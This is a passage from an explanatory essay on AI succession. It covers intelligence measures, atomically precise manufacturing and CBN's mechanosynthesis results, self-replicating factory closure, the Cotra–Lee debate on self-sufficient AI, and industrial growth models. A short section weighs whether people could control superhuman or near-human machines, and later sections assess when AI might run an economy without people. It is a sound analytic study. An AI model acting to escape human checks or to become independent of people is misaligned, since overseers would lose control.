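Kelly thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence, as this section has so far, as something a machine can have more or less of. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which most people could not do, yet it is much worse than people at nearly everything else. In Kelly's view, minds vary in many separate ways, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

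The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection to the idea of general intelligence in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation. He concludes that the environment is the bottleneck, so a better brain alone would not achieve very much.

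Chollet also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This argument is the weakest part of the essay. Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and says it concerns random problems, on which nothing can outperform brute-force search. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in this universe.

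Chollet's point about civilisation is much better. People with essentially the same brains as ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of human history. But *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that worries about superintelligence, points to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Chollet mocks the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world, and MIRI answers that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as we do, so the environment can't be the only bottleneck.

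Chollet's argument is also stronger against a single brilliant machine working alone than against a million machines employed across the economy. They would have laboratories, colleagues and a record of what had already failed. They would also start with most of what humanity has written down, so they wouldn't have to build a civilisation from nothing.

Kelly mostly answers his own objection. He says that no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task, but that machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting. A civilisation is also a group, whether of machines or people. No single person can perform surgery, fly an airliner and repair a power grid, but this doesn't prevent humanity from running the planet. A successor could consist of thousands of specialised systems, none of them smarter than humans in any general sense. Together, they would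 have to outdo people across the work that matters, and they could do this even if there were no agreed scale of intelligence.

They would have to cover nearly all of that work, though, or they would still need people.

### If machines stop somewhat above us

If machines became about as good as the best human specialist in each field, perhaps slightly better, and then stopped improving, much of the singularity literature would be wrong. Vinge's strong superhumanity would never arrive, and people could understand any particular thing the machines did if they took the time. Kurzweil's expansion of human intelligence by a factor of millions would not happen either, or would mean only more thoughts of the familiar kind. Forecasters could no longer assume that a superintelligence would quickly invent whatever else their forecasts needed, such as a way to copy a brain.

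The argument that people cannot control machines would be weaker too. Vinge compared people trying to use superhuman minds as tools to rabbits trying to use people as tools. A machine as capable as a very good engineer is not that far above people. Other engineers can check its work, with help from other machines of the same ability.

Replacement could still happen, because machines have advantages that don't depend on genius. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, and that skill is lost when the surgeon dies. Once developers have trained a machine to do the same work, they can make as many fully trained copies as their hardware can run. The copies don't sleep or retire, and they could all learn from one copy's mistake. If they also cost less than people, employers would have a reason to use them even if they were no cleverer.

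But for a succession of this kind, the machines would need chips, power and robots on a scale comparable to the human workforce, and they could not count on a brilliant invention to provide them. People would probably see the succession coming for years, and would have many chances to decide how many machines to build and which jobs to give them.

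## Whether machines can build things atom by atom

Machines no cleverer than a good engineer would have to rely on mines, robots and factories much like ours. Singularity writers often expect machines to have atomically precise manufacturing (APM) instead, with a desktop box that turns cheap chemicals into almost any product, including another such box. Chemists and physicists have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build such a box, and in 2026 a Canadian company produced the best experimental evidence so far.

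### Drexler's proposal

In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people who could design proteins could use them to make machinery that builds with atomic precision. His 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, made the idea famous. The book described assemblers, tiny mobile devices that would position molecules for chosen reactions and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

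Drexler's best argument came from living cells. A ribosome, for example, follows genetic instructions to join amino acids one at a time into a protein. According to *The future of nanotechnology*, by the physicist Richard Jones in Physics World, Drexler reasoned that if evolution could do this with soft materials and random design, engineers working with diamond ought to do much better.

The idea of roaming assemblers also led to the "grey goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the biosphere. In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, Drexler described a system more like a car factory. Conveyors carry small molecules to fixed devices, which bond them into tiny parts. Larger devices join those parts into progressively bigger ones until the object is finished. The process relies on mechanosynthesis, the forming or breaking of bonds by mechanically positioning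 the reacting molecules.

Open Philanthropy's review of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) and its risks lists the performance Drexler calculated. Each device would carry out more than a million operations per second. The factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours, and production equipment could double itself in the same time. Thirty doublings would turn one kilogram of equipment into a million tonnes in about three and a half days, if there were enough energy and raw materials.

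These speeds are possible because the parts are so small. A part a million times smaller travels a millionth of the distance, so it can repeat its motion a million times as often. A kilogram of tiny machines could therefore do far more work than a kilogram of large ones.

### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he raised two objections to a machine that builds by picking up atoms with tiny fingers. The fingers would be too fat, because they would themselves be made of atoms, and the number needed to control a reaction would not fit into the space where it happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

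*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and don't need to be held separately. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

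Smalley objected that the enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that is chemically unstable in water. Biology makes wood and bone, he wrote, but not silicon crystals, steel or aluminium, and without such materials a machine could hardly make a radio or a laser. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, because that was a vast field that had eluded chemists for centuries.

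Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, rather than random motion as in a solution. Controlling which molecules meet would prevent most unwanted reactions. If an arrangement still gave the wrong product, an engineer would choose other molecules or a different target.

Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, much as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

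Smalley's argument about fingers fails against the machine Drexler proposed, for the reason Drexler gave. Smalley's objection that only a short list of reactions would work is much better. The length of that list depends on how particular molecules react when pushed together, and in 2003 neither man had the experimental results to determine it.

The physicist Philip Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, made the same point more sympathetically. He considered computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules valid, but thought *Nanosystems* lacked the "low-level machine language" for it, the detailed reactions for specific materials. Nobody had yet performed even the most basic reaction in the book, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface. Moriarty expected the method to work for only a narrow range of materials, and he called the claim that it could make virtually anything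 fundamentally flawed.

### Jones and the jostling of small things

Jones objects to the engineering more than the chemistry. In Physics World, he imagines a submarine shrunk until it can travel through the bloodstream. Viscosity would dominate its motion, so it could not coast. Water molecules would bombard it constantly, causing Brownian motion, and its parts would flex at random. It would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

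Cells use these same effects. Random jostling brings their molecules together, and strong surface forces help the molecules assemble. Jones therefore expects advanced nanotechnology to be soft, wet and modelled on biology. He doesn't think Drexler's rigid machines contradict any physical law, but he judges them the approach least likely to deliver results.

The size of the jostling is easy to estimate. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, treats a positioning device as a spring. Its typical wobble is

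σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the spring's stiffness. With a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.13 nanometres. If an error requires a displacement of one nanometre, the device has to stray by about eight times its typical wobble, and the chance of finding it that far out is below one in 10^14. But placing single atoms leaves less room for error. If a displacement of 0.2 nanometres were enough to cause a mistake, the device would have to be 25 times as stiff to be equally reliable.

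Brownian motion doesn't rule out precise machines, but it makes them hard to build from small, flexible parts. In the forum discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a commenter replies that scanning microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. That is true, but only the end of the tip is tiny, and the rest of the instrument is large and rigid. In Drexler's factory, the arm and its motors would have to be tiny too. On friction, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that very small bearings could run dry, and that Drexler later analysed such bearings in detail.

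Cold and vacuum would remove much of the difficulty. Cooling a device from room temperature to 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, reduces its wobble nearly ninefold, and in a vacuum no water molecules hit it. Jones wrote on his blog that he would not rule out Drexler's machines working at 3 K in ultra-high vacuum. He found machines for ordinary conditions more interesting, largely because of their medical uses. Kurzweil's nanobots would have to work in the warm, wet conditions of the brain.

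### The verdict of 2006

The US Congress asked the National Academies to assess the subject. The result, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), neither endorsed Drexler's calculations nor found a specific mistake in them. The committee accepted that the calculations used established science but had trouble judging them because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such factories might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

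The committee also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether machines can build things atom by atom. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to the laboratory.

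### How to place two carbon atoms

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done some of the experiments the committee wanted. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund it, and Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors of its papers.

CBN uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap between them, which reveals the surface's shape atom by atom. The tip can also move atoms, but operators rarely know exactly which atoms are at its end, so they can't rely on it to react the same way twice.

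Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by reversing the arrangement. They build on a flat silicon terrace, tens of nanometres across, at the end of the moving part. Tall, identical molecules stand on the surface opposite, and each can both image the terrace and react with it. To change tools, the operators move to another molecule. The team used such molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon without applying a voltage, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had said that nobody could yet carry out this reaction, although *Nanosystems* had concentrated on diamond rather than silicon.

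In May 2026 the company reported that it could also add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 K in an ultra-high vacuum. Each placement goes like this:

1. A layer of hydrogen atoms covers the silicon and keeps it from reacting. The operators use voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogens on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, which leaves two silicon atoms free to form new bonds.
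2. They choose a tool, a molecule with three legs and a rigid cage for a body. On top it carries two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. A higher voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon very reactive. They do this away from the building site.
3. They line up the tool with the middle of the prepared pair and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement can drive the reaction.
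4. They bring the two surfaces together, draw them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they try again 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
5. At a critical distance, the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon.
6. As the surfaces separate, the tool pulls on the carbon until a bond breaks. Usually it is the bond between the carbon and the tool, so both carbon atoms stay on the silicon. The loose end then swings over and bonds to the second prepared silicon atom.
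7. They move to a fresh tool and use it to check the result.

The operators can't watch steps 5 and 6, which they infer from simulations and from the images before and after.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team also placed one carbon pair next to another (71 of 73) and attached a second pair to one already on the surface, making a chain of four carbon atoms (45 of 49). The hardest task, completing a second such chain right beside the first, worked in 27 of 32 attempts. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the whole sequence without an error. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

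Images from this kind of microscope don't identify the atoms, so the team compared each image with simulations. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) also provides a cross-check for the basic carbon pair. In that work, a CBN team with many of the same members produced the same structure by stripping hydrogen from gas molecules that had landed on silicon, a method that leaves the carbon's position to chance.

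Changing the tool can change the reaction. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen layer. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a version with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A run of 100 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, but the difference from the old tool is large. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the team removed it in a later step.

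These results settle part of the debate in Drexler's favour. Smalley had insisted that any such system would need a liquid medium, but CBN's does not. Its tools also hold and release a carbon pair, which answers Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, at least for this reaction. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from the cryonics movement, which has its own reasons to hope for molecular repair, reaches much the same conclusion.

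Smalley's short list has held up so far. CBN can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, attach a pair of carbon atoms to silicon, and attach a second pair to the first. These four reactions, all on one kind of surface, are far from enough to build a radio. CBN keeps the underlying data private as intellectual property, so the surest check would be for another laboratory to repeat the work.

### From eighteen atoms to a kilogram

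One kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. To place them all in 10^4 seconds, a factory must place 5 × 10^21 atoms per second. A device that performs a million operations per second, Drexler's rate, and places two atoms in each operation places two million atoms per second, so the factory needs about 2.5 × 10^15 devices.

That number is less absurd than it looks, because in a factory weighing one kilogram, each device and its share of the conveyors could contain 20 billion atoms, about as many as a cube of diamond half a micrometre wide. But CBN has no such device, only a laboratory microscope that places one pair at a time and takes pictures between placements. Even at one placement a minute, it would need about 5 × 10^19 years to build one kilogram.

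Errors are as serious a problem as speed. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, nine steps in a row all succeed about half the time (0.93^9 ≈ 0.52), and a hundred steps all succeed about once in 1,400 tries. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that the more parts an assembly process has to join, the more likely it is that one of them goes wrong.

Retrying would help a lot if failures left the site unchanged, but they often alter it. If they did no harm, three attempts with a 93 per cent success rate would all fail only about once in 3,000 times, and a hundred-step structure would come out right about 97 per cent of the time. Cowie and colleagues had 24 failures in 351 attempts across all four tasks. In nine, the tool pulled off a neighbouring hydrogen atom, and eleven left one-off features that nobody could explain.

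A device performing a million operations a second also couldn't stop to take a picture after each one, so it would need to get almost every one right. Drexler has suggested aiming for fewer than one error in a million operations. At that rate, a part made in 100,000 steps would be perfect about nine times in ten, and the factory could test its parts and throw away the bad ones, as ordinary factories do with screws.

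CBN's tools are also single-use. Each one gives up an iodine atom and then delivers two carbon atoms, so placing a kilogram of carbon would leave about five kilograms of iodine, plus the spent tools. A practical factory would have to reload the tools.

Building atom by atom also produces heat. Barrera and colleagues calculate that their hydrogen transfer releases about two electronvolts. If every carbon placement released as much, making a kilogram in 10^4 seconds would produce about 800 watts, roughly what a microwave oven uses. That is no trouble at room temperature. At 4 K, however, the thermodynamic minimum for removing it is 59 kilowatts of refrigeration power, compared with a little over 2 kilowatts at 77 K, so it matters that one of the tools works at 77 K.

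The largest gap is self-reproduction. A doubling time of three hours assumes that the process could make all of its own equipment. CBN's process doesn't yet make any of it, because the company makes its tools by ordinary chemical synthesis and its silicon tips by etching and heating wafers.

### Proteins and DNA

The other route begins with molecules that assemble themselves in water. Open Philanthropy calls this the soft route and work with scanning microscopes the hard route. Of the experts it interviewed, Drexler and Jones favoured the soft route, while Moriarty preferred the hard one. Drexler expects soft machines to build stiffer ones, which would build stiffer ones still, eventually producing the factories described in *Nanosystems*, but Jones is sceptical that soft machines can lead to hard ones.

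DNA is useful for self-assembly because its strands pair up according to simple rules. Designers can choose sequences that make the strands fold into a particular shape, and researchers have used this to make a box about 40 nanometres across with a lid that opens. The drawback of self-assembly is that every piece has to carry the information about where it belongs, so more complicated products need more distinct pieces.

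Drexler proposes getting round this with something like a 3D printer, 50 to 100 nanometres across, built from folded proteins or DNA. Light of three colours would drive its motors, which would move a tool over a growing object. The tool would only activate chosen spots, where building blocks from the surrounding liquid would attach. The operators would then wash in the next type of block and repeat. A gram of such printers would contain about 10^15 devices, and Drexler guesses, with a question mark, that it could make a gram of product a day. That is much slower than the rate in *Nanosystems*, but a machine that could copy itself every day would still multiply very fast.

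For decades, the difficulty of designing proteins held this route back. A protein is a chain of amino acids of twenty kinds, and their sequence determines how it folds. Even a short chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences (Tatsumi-Koga and Koga, 2026, *Protein engineering*). A designer has to find one that folds into the right shape and does something useful.

AI has made that search much easier. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes RFdiffusion, a program from the biochemist David Baker's laboratory that starts with a random arrangement of a protein's backbone and removes the noise step by step until it reaches a realistic protein. A user can specify the important part, such as the site where a reaction happens, and let the program generate the rest. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna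 and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which works with every atom. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* describes another method, which researchers used to design new enzymes about as active as ones improved by laboratory evolution. The enzymes' active parts matched the designs with nearly atomic precision.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler concludes that the long-standing obstacle has "melted away". He is largely right about the obstacle he named in 1981, designing proteins. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 methods, lists among the remaining limits the difficulty of designing proteins unlike the families common in the training data. But an enzyme that speeds up one reaction is only one component of Drexler's printer, which also needs motors,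 a stiff frame and a way to switch between building blocks, all working together. He grants that a long chain of developments is still to come.

Researchers are also working on Smalley's complaint that biology can't make the materials of modern technology. The materials scientist James De Yoreo and his colleagues, Baker among them, review designed proteins that steer the growth of inorganic crystals. ARIA, a British government research agency, wants to turn this into an industry. Its *Universal fabricators thesis* says that advanced manufacturing now has to trade volume against precision, and the agency hopes proteins can provide both. ARIA's *Universal fabricators* says the agency is funding 11 teams to develop scalable processes in which proteins assemble inorganic and composite materials. *BBNs towards universal fabricators* puts the programme's budget at £50 million. If the programme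 succeeds, otherwise ordinary factories would use proteins to make better materials for electronics and energy.

### What AI could speed up

AI could plausibly help most with design. CBN made a tool that does a different job by changing one atom and shortening three legs. There must be many possible tools, and an AI could propose and simulate them much faster than a team of chemists. It could also plan how a tool should approach, since CBN has mostly used straight in-and-out movements.

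But Kelly's point that simulations need checking against reality applies here too. When CBN's tool pulls away, the carbon–germanium bond should break and the carbon–silicon bond should hold. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, a difference of about 1 per cent that slightly favours the opposite outcome. In the laboratory, the tool still worked 93 per cent of the time, so an AI relying on those numbers might have rejected a working tool.

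AI is also starting to run laboratory experiments. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have trained a system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). An AI that operated CBN's microscopes could run overnight, recognise a failed step from the image and try a correction. A thousand such microscopes could test a thousand tools at once, but producing 2.5 × 10^15 devices would still require devices that can make more devices.

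The experts whom Open Philanthropy interviewed about a decade ago thought a sudden leap in dangerous capabilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret crash programme. They assumed the researchers would be human. Machines that did years of chemistry in months would shorten the warning, but they would have to pass through the same stages: tools that reload, longer lists of reactions, solid objects instead of patterns on a surface, and a device that builds part of another device. Of these, CBN has published only a slightly longer list of reactions as of December 2026.

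Drexler himself no longer thinks much depends on atomically precise manufacturing (APM). In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he calls AI pivotal and physical technologies secondary, because advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects. APM might take a long time to arrive, but an AI civilisation could start with existing factories.

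## Whether machines could run an economy without people

People work in existing factories and in the mines and power stations that supply them. An AI that could redesign every machine in a factory would still need somebody to replace a worn bearing. Its own chips and cooling pumps also fail, and the replacements come from suppliers who have suppliers of their own. To run an economy without people, machines would have to make and repair everything they depend on, including the equipment used to make it.

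### How a machine can copy itself

An old objection holds that no machine could build a complete copy of itself. It would have to work from a description of itself, and since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever. Von Neumann found a way round this in the 1940s. The biologist Sydney Brenner, in an interview on Web of Stories, goes through the components von Neumann's machine needs:

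- a constructor, which builds a machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates the description without following it
- a control, which runs the constructor and then the copier, and gives the new machine its own copy of the description

The description covers the constructor, the copier and the control. It needn't cover itself, because the copier reproduces it mark by mark, as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without cooking anything. Living cells work in much the same way, following the instructions in their DNA to make proteins and copying the DNA when they divide. According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve, not just copy themselves, which a growing crystal can do. A separate description makes this possible, because a change to it shows up in the next machine and all its descendants.

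Von Neumann imagined a robot copying itself from a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, point out that the robot is supplied with ready-made parts. Reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann's logic shows that self-copying is logically possible, but not where parts such as motors would come from.

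### Why 95 per cent is still dependence

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* reports on a 1980 NASA summer study, which sketched a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the design. A rocket would land a 100-ton "seed". Some of its robots would strip-mine the lunar soil, and others would melt it with focused sunlight to pave a floor. The rest of the factory would extract metals, cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. It would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for a second factory. The figures were crude estimates, meant to show that the idea was feasible.

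The study's most useful idea is closure. A factory has full closure if it can supply all the materials, parts, energy and information needed to build another factory like itself, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the list of parts must include every tool that makes a part.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts". These were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and people would send them from Earth.

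Suppose a factory has 95 per cent closure by weight, so that every 1,000 tonnes of new machinery needs 50 tonnes of parts from outside. If it starts at 1,000 tonnes and doubles every year, it needs 50 tonnes in the first year. In the tenth year it adds 512,000 tonnes and needs 25,600 tonnes from outside. The need grows as fast as the factory does. If the outside supply stays at 50 tonnes a year, exponential growth stops:

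| Closure | Outside parts per 1,000 tonnes of new machinery | Most it can add in a year with 50 tonnes of outside parts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 10 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1 tonne | 50,000 tonnes |
| 100% | none | no limit from parts |

If the supply ended altogether, the factory would begin to decay, since it couldn't replace its own worn-out chips.

Closing the gap is hard because each machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of missing parts stops growing only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If the average is a half, for example, a list of 1,000 missing parts grows to 2,000 and stops.

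Earth's economy as a whole has closure, because all of its machines come from other machines on Earth. But people still do much of the work. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that removing every person from any major sector would reduce its output to zero, and that this has always been true. Combine harvesters have made farmers far more productive, but the machines do not run without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could first produce anything in a sector, however badly. A self-sufficient AI population would need at least adequacy in every sector it relied on.

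### Ten years, fifty years or never

In January 2026, Cotra estimated that self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself without humans, might exist within five years and would more likely than not exist within ten. On that estimate, a plague that killed everyone in early 2036 would probably leave machines able to keep going for centuries.

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), listed 21 technologies that AIs would need and concluded that full independence could take more than a century with the technology of the time. Its difficulty ratings came from language models,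 so I wouldn't give that figure much weight.

Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly about hands. Lee calls the human hand miraculous for its many touch sensors and fine control of force. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it is harder. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides good evidence for this. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so fairly simple hardware can do skilled work under competent control. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after existing machines were modified with bigger knobs.

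Durability looks like a more serious problem. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But if its elbow motor wore out beyond repair after one week, it would have earned only about $5,000. Lee remembers visiting the company Starship six years earlier and concluding that its pavement delivery robots would soon be everywhere. The robots worked, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

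Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost the thousands of specialists who know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AIs on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's example is a strong argument that machines would struggle if people suddenly disappeared, but it is weaker if the machines had already worked beside those specialists for ten years.

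Cotra's answer therefore depends on incentives. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, so they have good reason to automate chip production. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive is weaker for the many suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work there. Lee expects firms to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to pay a person to do the rest.

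I think this is Lee's best argument. A mining company makes money by cutting costs, and gains nothing extra from a mine that could survive a plague. If one cheap worker can do the last 1 per cent of the work, the company has little reason to spend millions on a robot for it. In 1981 Freitas and Zachary described a plant that the Japanese firm Fanuc was about to open, in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The plant was still to have 100 supervisors, and 200 once it had expanded, which was less than a tenth of the usual workforce.

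The jobs left for people are also spread across many places. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to support a largely automated AI civilisation. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because people would still have to work on site, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people and would like someone to track the number as it falls. That number would be a much better guide than impressive robot videos to how close machines are to running an economy without people.

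### Three stages of industrial growth

If machines did learn to do all physical work, they could build more machines, which could build more still. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the resulting growth into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AIs watch workers through cameras and advise them in real time. Better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold.
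2. **Robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and build further robots and factories. No single robot copies itself, but the whole collection of machines does.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and copy themselves much faster than large ones can.

The estimate of a tenfold gain in the first stage seems optimistic. It assumes, for instance, that AI could roughly triple the productivity of average firms, bringing them about level with the best ones. Some of the best firms' advantage probably comes from things that advice can't provide, such as newer equipment.

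The second stage matters most for succession. When the note was written, the world's robot population had most recently taken six years to double. Forethought estimates that a fully automated industry could double it in about one year. American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce the value of their buildings and equipment. Running factories around the clock would roughly offset the cost of replacing human labour, and better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four.

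Growing from five million robots to five billion, a thousandfold increase, takes ten doublings. That would take sixty years if the number of robots doubled every six years, but ten years if it doubled every year.

### What the industrial tables imply

Binder reached a similar figure in 2026 by a more detailed method. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder uses them to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output back into growth. Von Neumann worked out this mathematics too. In outline:

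x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, Ax is the inputs they use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. The task is to find the mix of industries that maximises g. For example, if a single industry spends half its output on inputs and repairs, and needs equipment worth a year's output, then g is 0.5 and the industry doubles in about 1.4 years.

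If robots and computers replaced workers across the whole American economy, the growth rate g would be between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, depending on how many hours the factories run. The economy would double in nine months to 1.2 years, or in 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consumed a reasonable share of the output. These figures include construction delays and assume no new technology beyond that needed to replace the workers.

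Growth would be slower at first, because much of today's economy produces things like restaurant meals rather than machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production would take about four years to double, then about two years to double again. If each later doubling took a year, a thousandfold increase would take about fourteen years in total.

The two methods' similar answers are reassuring, but the methods are less independent than they look, because both use American industrial statistics and assume that robots can do every job. The tables show how fast an economy could grow if Cotra is right, so they can't settle the argument between Cotra and Lee.

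Binder also considers an economy in which some jobs resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, freed workers could move into those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good reply to the claim that a few jobs that are hard to automate would prevent rapid growth. Such an economy could grow twentyfold in under five years, but like the 95 per cent factory, it would stop if the people left.

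Averages can also hide vitamin parts. The tables cover about 400 industries, so a single irreplaceable machine is counted within a larger category. Commenters on *Part 1* suggested that the real bottleneck would be advanced chips, especially the lithography machines that print them. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but concedes that the tables might hide such a bottleneck.

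### Materials, energy, law and experience

Metals would barely slow the first few doublings. Mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output, so even if copper and nickel mines needed two or three times as much equipment per tonne, Binder's growth rate would fall only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

Ten doublings, however, would make the economy about a thousand times larger, and it could not simply use a thousand times as much of every material. Nearly all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. A thousand times as much would be 800 billion tonnes, but geologists estimate the world's total resources at 5 or 6 billion. Below a grade of roughly 0.1 per cent, copper is held inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

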